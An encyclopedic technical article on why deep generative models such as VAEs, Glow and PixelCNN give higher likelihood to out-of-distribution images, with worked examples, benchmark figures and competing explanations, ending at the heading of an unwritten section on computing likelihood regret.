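# Likelihood regret as an out-of-distribution score for deep generative models

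## Out-of-distribution detection and the variational autoencoder

Likelihood regret is a score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that come from a different distribution than a generative model's training data. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) proposed it in *Likelihood Regret* for variational autoencoders (VAEs), neural networks that learn a probability distribution over images through a short code of hidden variables. These models should give out-of-distribution images low likelihood, but they often give them higher likelihood than they give to images like those in the training set. Likelihood regret measures how much the model's likelihood bound improves after re-fitting the inference step to the single image being tested. A large improvement suggests that the image is out-of-distribution.

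### The detection task

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection separates in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data, from OOD inputs, which come from a different one. Neural networks seldom indicate reliably that an input is OOD. For example, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a handwritten-digit classifier given random Gaussian noise had an average confidence of 91% in its predicted digits.

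*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) sorts the fields that work on versions of this task mainly by their training data. Anomaly detection allows some abnormal examples in the training set, while novelty detection assumes a clean set with none. Open-set recognition and much OOD work start from labelled data and must also classify familiar inputs correctly. Likelihood regret needs a clean training set but no labels, so methods that rely on a classifier's confidence cannot be used in its setting.

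The training set consists of samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from an unknown distribution $p(x)$. The detector computes a score $s(x)$ for a new input, where a high score means the input is probably foreign, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more foreign inputs but raises more false alarms, and Xiao and colleagues leave the choice to the application. They require the detector to judge one input at a time. Some earlier methods decide only whether a whole batch of inputs is foreign, which is of little use to a system that has to act on a single image.

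The designer of such a detector does not know in advance what the foreign inputs will be. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite a theorem by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn perfect detection of every kind of OOD input from ID data alone. The meaning of "foreign" also varies. Xiao and colleagues formally define an OOD input as one with low density under $p(x)$, but their experiments, like nearly all in this literature, label an image by the dataset it came from. The two criteria usually agree, but a photograph of a truck from another dataset could easily fall where the training distribution is dense.

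### Why likelihood looked like the natural score

A generative model trained by maximum likelihood is an estimate of $p(x)$, so it seems to supply exactly the quantity that the definition calls for. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the idea back to Bishop in 1994: fit a density model to the training inputs, and decline to make a prediction wherever the density is too low. The supporting argument is short. Write $p_\theta(x)$ for the likelihood, the probability or density that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, then splits into two parts:

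$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\right] = -\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] - H[p].$$

Because the entropy $H[p]$ does not depend on the model, raising the average log-likelihood of the training data brings $p_\theta$ closer to $p$, and a good enough model should give low values wherever $p$ is low.

Järve and colleagues also give a condition under which ranking inputs by low likelihood is optimal. Let ID inputs have density $p_I(x)$ and foreign inputs density $p_O(x)$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the optimal ranking orders inputs by the ratio $p_O(x)/p_I(x)$. If foreign inputs are uniformly distributed over the input space, $p_O$ is constant, and this ranking is the same as ranking by low likelihood.

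This argument depends heavily on the assumption that foreign data are uniformly distributed. Photographs of house numbers occupy a tiny and highly structured part of the space of all pixel arrays, so as foreign data they are far from uniform. Uniformity also depends on the coordinates. Järve and colleagues illustrate that a simple monotone stretching of the axis can make the denser of two points the less dense one, which is why they estimate densities on a classifier's internal features instead of on pixels.

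*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls likelihood a "central paradigm" for detection without labels. However, according to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), raw likelihood is not a reliable indicator of whether an input is out-of-distribution. Methods that modify or reinterpret likelihood were developed to address this problem, and the first paper lists likelihood regret among them.

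### The variational autoencoder and its bounds

Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. The model treats each image $x$ as generated from a hidden code $z$, a vector of numbers much shorter than the image. To generate an image, it first samples $z$ from a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. A neural network, the decoder, then turns $z$ into a distribution over images, $p_\theta(x|z)$. In the VAEs of Xiao and colleagues, the code has 100 dimensions, and for every pixel value the decoder outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible intensities.

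The likelihood of an image is its probability averaged over all codes:

$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

This integral is intractable for a neural decoder. Most codes are very unlikely to produce a given image, so a second network, the encoder, finds the few that are likely to. The encoder, with parameters $\phi$, takes $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$ for each code dimension. These define a Gaussian $q_\phi(z|x)$, which approximates the true posterior $p_\theta(z|x)$, the distribution of codes that could have produced the image.

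With the encoder in place there is a computable lower bound on the log-likelihood, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x|z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right].$$

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder can reconstruct the original image from codes sampled from the encoder's Gaussian. The second is a penalty for moving the code distribution away from the prior. For Gaussians it has a closed form, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2)$, summed over the code dimensions. A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the penalty, and one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to maximise the ELBO over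 the training set.

The gap between the two sides of the inequality equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)]$, the divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the true posterior. An image can therefore have a low ELBO either because no code lets the decoder explain it well, or because good codes exist but the encoder misses them. The second can happen because the same encoder is used for every image and is trained only on ID ones. Likelihood regret measures this shortfall from the encoder.

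Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, found a way to narrow the gap without changing either network. They draw $K$ codes from the encoder instead of one, weight each by how well it accounts for the image, and average the weights before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_K(x;\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z^1,\dots,z^K\sim q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_\theta(x|z^k)\,p(z^k)}{q_\phi(z^k|x)}\right].$$

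With $K=1$ this is the ELBO. Burda and colleagues prove that more samples never loosen the bound, and that it converges to the true log-likelihood as $K$ grows, provided the weights are bounded. *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives the ordering as $\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathrm{ELBO} \le \mathcal{L}_K \le \log p_\theta(x)$.

Suppose two sampled codes have log-weights of −10 and −20. The ELBO averages the logarithms, which gives −15. The importance-weighted bound averages the weights before taking the logarithm, which gives about −10.7 because the better code dominates the average. It therefore penalizes an encoder much less for finding good codes only some of the time. Xiao and colleagues use this bound to estimate the log-likelihood of their VAEs, so a VAE "likelihood" in this literature is normally an estimate of a lower bound.

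### Models with exact likelihoods

Normalizing flows and autoregressive models compute the likelihood exactly, so they need no bound. A normalizing flow such as *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) passes the image through a chain of invertible layers to a code of the same size. The log-likelihood is the log-density of that code plus a term for how much the layers stretch or shrink space, $\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_\theta(z) + \log|\det(dz/dx)|$. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN, from *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016), assigns each pixel a probability based on the pixels above it and to its left, and multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood.

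Unlike Glow and PixelCNN, a VAE forces each image through a narrow code. Xiao and colleagues think this is probably why the average likelihoods of different datasets are closer together under a VAE, which makes out-of-distribution detection harder.

### Bits per dimension

Log-likelihoods of whole images are large negative numbers that grow with image size, so authors usually report bits per dimension (BPD):

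$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = \frac{-\log p_\theta(x)}{d\,\log 2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, counting each colour channel separately. Lower BPD means higher likelihood. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that BPD is the average number of bits an ideal lossless compressor based on the model would use for each value. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 intensities has a BPD of exactly 8.

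A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 VAE of Xiao and colleagues averages 4.12 bits per dimension (BPD) on test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. That is 4.12 × 3,072 ≈ 12,657 bits per image, or an average log-likelihood of about −8,773 nats. Small differences in BPD therefore correspond to enormous likelihood ratios, since a difference of 0.1 BPD is 213 nats per image. The units are easy to confuse, and Xiao and colleagues describe one gap between average BPDs as 1.86 nats when it is 1.86 BPD, or nearly 4,000 nats per image.

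### AUROC

Comparing detectors by accuracy would require fixing a threshold for each, so researchers usually compare them by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here an OOD input, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

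Suppose three ID images have scores 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD images have scores 3, 5 and 6. The OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The exception is the pair with OOD score 3 and ID score 4. Reversing the sign of every score would make the AUROC 1/9, or 0.11.

An AUROC near 0 is thus a different failure from one near 0.5. When the AUROC is near 0, the score separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order, so out-of-distribution inputs look more typical than in-distribution ones. Reversing the sign of the score would fix this for one out-of-distribution dataset but ruin detection on any other that the score had ranked correctly, and the designer does not know in advance which kind the detector will encounter.

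AUROC also does not account for how common foreign inputs are, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. If one image in a thousand is foreign, a detector that catches 80% of foreign images and wrongly flags 10% of ID ones raises about 125 false alarms for each foreign image it catches. Xiao and colleagues test on 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD images at a time, a balance that would be rare in deployment.

### The image datasets

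Most experiments on likelihood regret train a model on one public image collection and test it on others. The usual shorthand names the training set first, so CIFAR-10/SVHN means a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on whether it can flag SVHN images.

| Dataset | Content |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale, 28×28 pixels |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags in 10 categories, greyscale, 28×28 |
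| KMNIST | Cursive Japanese characters in 10 classes, greyscale, 28×28 |
| notMNIST | Characters from printed typefaces, greyscale |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles in 10 classes, 32×32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Colour photographs in 100 classes, 32×32 |
| SVHN | Colour photographs of house numbers, 32×32 |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces |
| LSUN | Photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, towers and churches |
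| Noise | Synthetic: a random intensity from 0 to 255 for each pixel |
| Constant | Synthetic: one random intensity per colour channel, filling the whole image |

Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST deliberately copy MNIST's format. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) built its dataset from product pictures on the website of the retailer Zalando. This Xiao is not the one who proposed likelihood regret. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) took KMNIST from scans of 35 books printed in the 18th century. SVHN needs some care because *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports a distribution mismatch in it.

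Xiao and colleagues resize every image to 32×32 so that one model can run on all of these datasets. Their Fashion-MNIST models use only the first channel of a colour image, and their CIFAR-10 models use a greyscale image copied into all three channels. A CIFAR-10 model therefore receives MNIST digits with three identical channels, which are rare in its training photographs.

The noise images are the closest match to the uniform out-of-distribution data assumed in the optimality result, so they are the test where theory supports using plain likelihood. Independent uniform values carry 8 bits each, so no model can average fewer than 8 BPD on them. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless report 5.98 for their CIFAR-10 VAE, so either that figure is wrong or their noise values were not all independent. Using one grey value for all three channels, or enlarging a smaller noise image to 32×32, would explain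 the figure.

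## When a generative model gives higher likelihood to the wrong images

In 2018 two groups independently found that generative models often give images from other datasets higher likelihood than images from their training distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model, made small enough to fit on one GPU, on CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension (BPD) under this model, and SVHN house numbers averaged 2.389. Lower BPD means higher likelihood, so the log-likelihood of SVHN images was about 2,290 nats higher on average. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST likewise gave 2.958 BPD to Fashion-MNIST test images and 1.833 to MNIST digits.

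Histograms of the individual log-likelihoods show the whole out-of-distribution set shifted upward, so a few extreme images did not cause these averages. A Glow trained on CelebA faces also gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, gave higher likelihood to SVHN by a wide margin and to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by a modest one. PixelCNNs and VAEs behaved in the same way. SVHN had the lower BPD throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. The most likely inputs in these tests were blank images. A uniform mid-grey image had 0.589 BPD under the CIFAR-10 model, while random noise had 15.773.

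Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) reported the same reversal as AUROCs in *WAIC, but Why?*. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.075, so the SVHN image had the higher likelihood in more than nine pairs out of ten. For a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.423, slightly worse than guessing. However, the same Glow's likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly and from shrunken ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.938.

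### The gap in three kinds of model

Xiao and colleagues trained a VAE, a Glow and a PixelCNN on each of two datasets and measured the average BPD of several test sets.

| Trained on | Tested on | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |
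| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant | 4.21 | 1.35 | 4.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 8.89 | 8.96 | 7.71 |

The VAE has the smallest average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, at 0.49 BPD, or about 1,040 nats per image over 3,072 pixel values. The gap is about 2,980 nats for Glow and 2,510 for PixelCNN. The VAE's likelihood is still not a usable detector, with an AUROC of 0.193 on CIFAR-10/SVHN and 0.008 on CIFAR-10/MNIST. In the MNIST case, it gives nearly every digit a higher likelihood than nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph.

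The table also shows that simple images don't always get higher likelihoods, since constant images are less likely than clothes under the Fashion-MNIST VAE and PixelCNN. Each of these constant images has a random grey level, whereas most Fashion-MNIST pictures have black backgrounds, and the blank image that got such a high likelihood under the Fashion-MNIST Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues was entirely black. The noise row calls for the same caution as before, because PixelCNN's 7.71 is also below 8 bits.

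The reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN occurs only when the model is trained on CIFAR-10. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihood, and the SVHN-trained VAE of Xiao and colleagues detects CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.982. Newer flows show the same pattern. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested ResFlow, a flow built from invertible residual networks, and measured an AUROC of 0.026 when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and 0.997 with the datasets swapped. However, training on a simple dataset does not remove the fault, since the SVHN-trained VAE has an AUROC of only 0.213 against constant images, which are even simpler.

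### A Gaussian model with the same fault

Neural networks are not needed to produce this reversal. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions as the model, and suppose that it fits its training distribution perfectly. Its log-density is

$$\log p_\theta(x) = -\tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2.$$

Samples from the model have an average squared length of 3,072. Out-of-distribution data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 in each dimension have an average squared length of 768, so their log-likelihood is higher by ½ × (3,072 − 768) = 1,152 nats on average. That is 0.54 BPD, which happens to be close to the VAE's gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

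This example illustrates all four main explanations of the reversal, but some apply to images better than others.

### Variance and curvature

Nalisnick and colleagues start from the spread of the data. They expand $\log p_\theta$ to second order around a point $x_0$ and assume that the training data and the foreign data both have their mean there. Let $p$ be the training distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $p_O$ the foreign distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma_O$. The difference in average log-likelihood is then

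$$\mathbb{E}_{p_O}[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p_\theta] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_O - \Sigma)\right\}.$$

If the log-likelihood curves downward around the mean, data closer to the mean get higher likelihoods. The formula is exact for the Gaussian example and gives 1,152.

To apply it to images they built a Glow whose layers change volume by the same amount for every input, so that the volume term cannot favour any image. This model still preferred SVHN. With a Gaussian code of variance $\sigma_\psi^2$, its predicted gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is

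$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right].$$

Each $\alpha_c$ depends on the network's weights for one colour channel. Each number is the amount by which CIFAR-10's total pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in that channel, for example 61.9 against 49.6 in the first. Because the $\alpha_c$ are squared, the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. It also explains the asymmetry, because its sign depends on which dataset has the smaller variance, not on which one the model was trained on.

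Two observations support this account. Moving pixel values toward mid-grey, which reduces their variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets compared, and a Glow model trained on it assigns higher likelihood to the other datasets than to ImageNet.

The derivation is only a rough approximation. It treats pixels as uncorrelated, which is far from true in photographs, and it keeps only the effect of each pixel on the code value at the same position. Since the result holds for any weights, it also leaves out whatever the network learned. It does not cover an ordinary Glow, whose layers scale as well as shift. In that model, the density of the codes was slightly higher for CIFAR-10, but the volume term reversed the order.

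### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, apply the decomposition that justifies maximum-likelihood training to the foreign data as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_O}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p_O\,\|\,p_\theta\right] - H[p_O].$$

The entropy term, which training can ignore, differs from one dataset to another. Subtracting the same identity for the training distribution shows that foreign data have the higher average log-likelihood exactly when

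$$H[p] - H[p_O] > D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p_O\,\|\,p_\theta\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p\,\|\,p_\theta\right].$$

When a model fits its training data perfectly, foreign data get a higher average log-likelihood than the training data if their entropy is lower by more than their divergence from the model. The model in the Gaussian example does fit its training data perfectly. The entropy difference is 2,129 nats and the divergence is 977 nats, so the foreign data's average log-likelihood is higher by 2,129 − 977 = 1,152 nats.

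A higher average log-likelihood for foreign inputs does not guarantee that a random foreign input will usually have a higher likelihood than a random ID input. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that it does. If $m$ is the average gap and $s^2$ is the sum of the variances of the two sets of log-likelihoods, this probability is at least $1 - s^2/m^2$. In the Gaussian example, $s^2$ is 1,632 and the probability is at least 99.8%. For real images, the bound is useful only if the log-likelihoods within each dataset vary little compared with the gap.

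Nalisnick and colleagues report that a Glow trained on SVHN averages 2.057 BPD on SVHN test images, while one trained on CIFAR-10 averages 2.389 on the same images. Training on CIFAR-10 instead of SVHN therefore adds only 0.33 BPD, or about 707 nats per image. CIFAR-10 test images average 3.464 BPD even under the model trained on CIFAR-10, so the difference in difficulty between the datasets is roughly four times the penalty for using the wrong model.

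Kim and Yoon tested the entropy account by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only, which raises their entropy. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, the AUROC of likelihood rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once its standard deviation passed about 0.01, or roughly 2.5 of the 256 intensity levels. They also prove that, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in $d$ dimensions, the average advantage of ID data is at least

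$$\frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2H[p_O]/d} + 2\pi e\sigma^2\right) - H[p] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p\,\|\,p_\theta\right],$$

which grows with $\sigma$. In the Gaussian example, noise of variance 0.75 turns the foreign data into exact copies of the model's own samples, and both the bound and the true gap reach zero.

This experiment is the most direct recent support for the entropy account, but it does not isolate the effect of entropy. Adding faint noise to a smooth photograph also makes the image a worse fit to a model of photographs, so the divergence term probably rises too. The proof drops the divergence term because it is never negative.

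The entropy identity holds for any model and any data, but how much of the reversal comes from entropy is open to dispute. Entropy does not explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 fits SVHN so well, and some results depend on how well the model fits the data. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, a ResFlow trained on Fashion-MNIST detects MNIST with an AUROC of 0.880, while the VAE and Glow of Xiao and colleagues both give MNIST the higher likelihood. The entropies of the two datasets do not depend on the model, so the difference must come from how well each model fits them or from preprocessing, as Kim and Yoon copy the grey channel three times.

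*Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) breaks the fit down further for VAEs by splitting a dataset's average ELBO into two penalties. One is the divergence between the prior and the combined distribution of the dataset's codes. The other combines the dataset's entropy with terms for how much information the codes carry about the images. A standard Gaussian prior is broad, so it can cover the codes of out-of-distribution images as well as those of training images. In a two-dimensional projection of the codes from a Fashion-MNIST model, clothes and digits formed clearly separate groups, but samples from the prior were much harder to tell apart from the digits. Part of the VAE's error may therefore come from its prior, and the general entropy identity does not show this.

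### High density and low probability

A density is a probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ from it. This region is called the typical set in information theory, and it contains the inputs whose log-density is close to its average value, $-H[p]$.

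In the 3,072-dimensional example, the log-density of the model's own samples has a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The foreign data have a log-density 1,152 nats above the samples' average, or about 29 standard deviations. That is too high for genuine samples, so a two-sided test would reject the foreign data. This suggests that likelihood is the right quantity to test and that the mistake is to flag only low values.

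Real models fit this picture less well. Choi and colleagues suggest that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 maps SVHN images closer to the origin of its code space. A Glow code has 3,072 dimensions, so training images should lie about 55.4 from the origin, but the average distances for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA all fell between 42 and 54. Scoring images by their distance from the expected shell gave an AUROC of 0.744 for SVHN, but 0.229 for CelebA and 0.123 for ImageNet. Choi and colleagues call it premature to treat typicality as the sole cause. The result above for an ordinary Glow also suggests that other causes are involved, because the volume term favoured SVHN and the code density did not.

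Typicality also cannot help when out-of-distribution images have ordinary likelihoods. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that another dataset can match the training data's average log-likelihood through a different combination of entropy and divergence. This may well happen with similar photographs. Under the CIFAR-10 VAE of Xiao and colleagues, likelihood has an AUROC of 0.494 against LSUN scenes and 0.465 against CelebA faces, so images from either dataset are about as likely as CIFAR-10 images.

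In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain the idea geometrically, without relying on a Gaussian shell. They note that these models never generate the foreign images to which they assign high likelihood. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave its own generated images notably lower likelihood than MNIST digits. Both facts make sense if the foreign images lie in regions of high density and negligible probability. The researchers found the same reversal in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

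Their example is a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians in three dimensions. The ID component has weight $1-\delta$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller standard deviation $\varepsilon$ in the third. The foreign component has a tiny weight $\delta$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The density is higher at the foreign centre than at the ID centre whenever $\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$. With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, it is about 1,000 times higher, yet only about one sample in a million comes from the foreign component.

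The local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data can vary around a point, helps explain the asymmetry. In the example, each dimension lost shrinks the volume that the probability fills by a factor of $\sigma/\varepsilon$, here a billion. Simpler data therefore fill so little volume that a model can give them high density using almost no probability. To give high density to more complex foreign data, the model would have to place a lot of probability there, and it would then generate such images.

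The geometry shows how a reversal can happen, but it does not show that one must happen or explain why the stray peak should lie on house numbers rather than on some other simple set of images. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that this would be an unbelievable coincidence without a further explanation. They take that explanation from earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues on what flows learn from pixels.

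### Low-level pixel statistics

According to Kamkari and colleagues, that work found that the convolutional layers of flows concentrate on fine local detail and on correlations between neighbouring pixels. Images of house numbers and animals share most of these properties. A model that learns neighbouring pixels are usually similar will give high likelihood to any smooth image, and SVHN images are smoother than most of CIFAR-10. This would explain why the divergence between SVHN and a CIFAR-10 model is so small. The evidence comes mainly from flows, and Kamkari and colleagues only hypothesise that other models behave similarly.

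VAEs can also give higher likelihood to the wrong images, even though they pass each image through a short code. Many early detectors relied on VAEs reconstructing out-of-distribution images badly, but Xiao and colleagues found that their VAEs reconstruct them surprisingly well, including SVHN images under a CIFAR-10 model. Good reconstruction isn't necessary for the failure, however. When Choi and colleagues trained a VAE on Fashion-MNIST, it turned MNIST digits into barely recognisable shapes, but the reconstruction term had about the same value for digits and clothes.

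Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, traced part of this to the decoder's output distribution. The simplest case is a Bernoulli decoder, which treats each pixel intensity $x$ between 0 and 1 as a probability. If the decoder reproduces the pixel perfectly, its contribution to the reconstruction term is

$$x\log x + (1-x)\log(1-x).$$

Under a Bernoulli decoder, a perfectly reconstructed pixel has a log-likelihood of 0 if it is black or white and −0.69 if it is mid-grey. A mid-grey image of 1,024 pixels therefore scores about 710 nats lower than a black one, even when both are reconstructed perfectly. Chauhan and colleagues found a similar U-shaped bias with the continuous Bernoulli, which adapts the distribution to values between 0 and 1. This bias favours digits on a black background, which is a likely reason why badly reconstructed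 digits could match clothes in the experiment of Choi and colleagues, whose decoder was also Bernoulli.

The VAEs of Xiao and colleagues use a categorical decoder, which assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible pixel values. In theory this decoder has no intensity bias, because a perfect prediction has probability 1 whatever the value. But Chauhan and colleagues measured the same U shape on a CelebA model. The decoder concentrates its probability on the correct value when the target pixel is near black or white, but spreads it over neighbouring values when the pixel is mid-grey.

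Contrast also biases the likelihood, in a direction that depends on the decoder. VAEs with a continuous Bernoulli decoder give high-contrast images higher likelihood, while those with a categorical decoder give them lower likelihood because they reconstruct them less accurately. The categorical result agrees with the explanation of Nalisnick and colleagues, whose VAEs also used categorical outputs, that low-variance images receive higher likelihood. The continuous Bernoulli result contradicts this explanation, so low variance cannot be a general cause of high likelihood in VAEs.

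Chauhan and colleagues corrected for the biases from pixel intensity and contrast by subtracting the score for perfect reconstruction and normalising the contrast of every image. The AUROC on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST became perfect, and for a CelebA model it rose from 0.47–0.79, depending on the out-of-distribution photographs, to 0.85–0.88. Models trained on CIFAR-10 remained poor detectors. Pixel intensity and contrast seem to explain most of the failure on simple, uniform datasets but less of it on varied photographs.

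### Whether a perfect model would fail too

So far the trouble could lie in imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the exact density would not be enough. Their starting point is that whether an input is an outlier should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. Density does depend on them, because stretching the space around a point lowers its density. An invertible function $f$ changes it to

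$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

They prove two results about how a change of coordinates can alter densities. Under mild conditions, for any choice of positive density at each point, there is a continuous invertible change of coordinates that produces those densities, so it can reverse the entire ranking. In two or more dimensions, there is also a change of coordinates that swaps the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests also fail because a change of coordinates can map any such distribution to a uniform one, where every point has the same density and every input passes.

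Their pixel example works without unusual coordinates. Nearly all pixels in an artificial image are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube of colours with volume 1,000. About one in 1,001 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, each within its own cube of volume 1. (The paper prints the white share as $1001^{-3}$, but its densities require $1/1001$.) White and black then have the same density, about 0.001, while the dark grey has 0.0001. A perfect density model would flag the grey pixels, which are almost invisible among the black ones, and accept the white pixels, which a person would pick out first.

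It is less clear how much this matters for image benchmarks. The theorems show that bad coordinates exist, but not that pixels are bad coordinates or why simpler datasets get higher likelihoods. They also apply only to continuous inputs. A VAE with a categorical decoder assigns probabilities to discrete images, and relabelling those images does not change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this limit, but argue that the choice of how to discretize inputs is similarly arbitrary. They conclude that a detector needs an explicit assumption about what out-of-distribution data look like.

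Zhang and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view and attribute the problem to poor model fit. They assume that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the true CIFAR-10 density of an SVHN image is zero and any high value must be an estimation error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of this. If the two distributions do not overlap and the model is perfect, the divergence in their identity is infinite and out-of-distribution data can never receive higher likelihood, so the observed reversal suggests that misfit plays some role. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the distributions are disjoint, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere.

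A tiny misfit can be enough to give foreign images higher likelihood than training images. Suppose a model equals the true density except for a trace of foreign data, $p_\theta = (1-\delta)\,p + \delta\,p_O$, with $\delta = e^{-100}$. Its average log-likelihood on training data falls by less than $10^{-43}$ nats, too little to detect during training, and it would never generate a foreign image in practice. Yet its average log-likelihood on foreign data is at least $-H[p_O] - 100$. Foreign images therefore get a higher average log-likelihood than training images once their entropy is lower by slightly more than 100 nats, or 0.05 BPD, even if the two distributions have no image in common. Maximum-likelihood training hardly penalises such an error, so a model that fits the training data well can still have it.

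This agrees with Kamkari and colleagues' view that a model can be accurate overall but wrong in a region of very small volume. None of these accounts derives how much probability a network trained only on CIFAR-10 will wrongly place near SVHN. In 2024, Li and colleagues still described the ultimate cause as unresolved.

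## How likelihood regret is defined and computed

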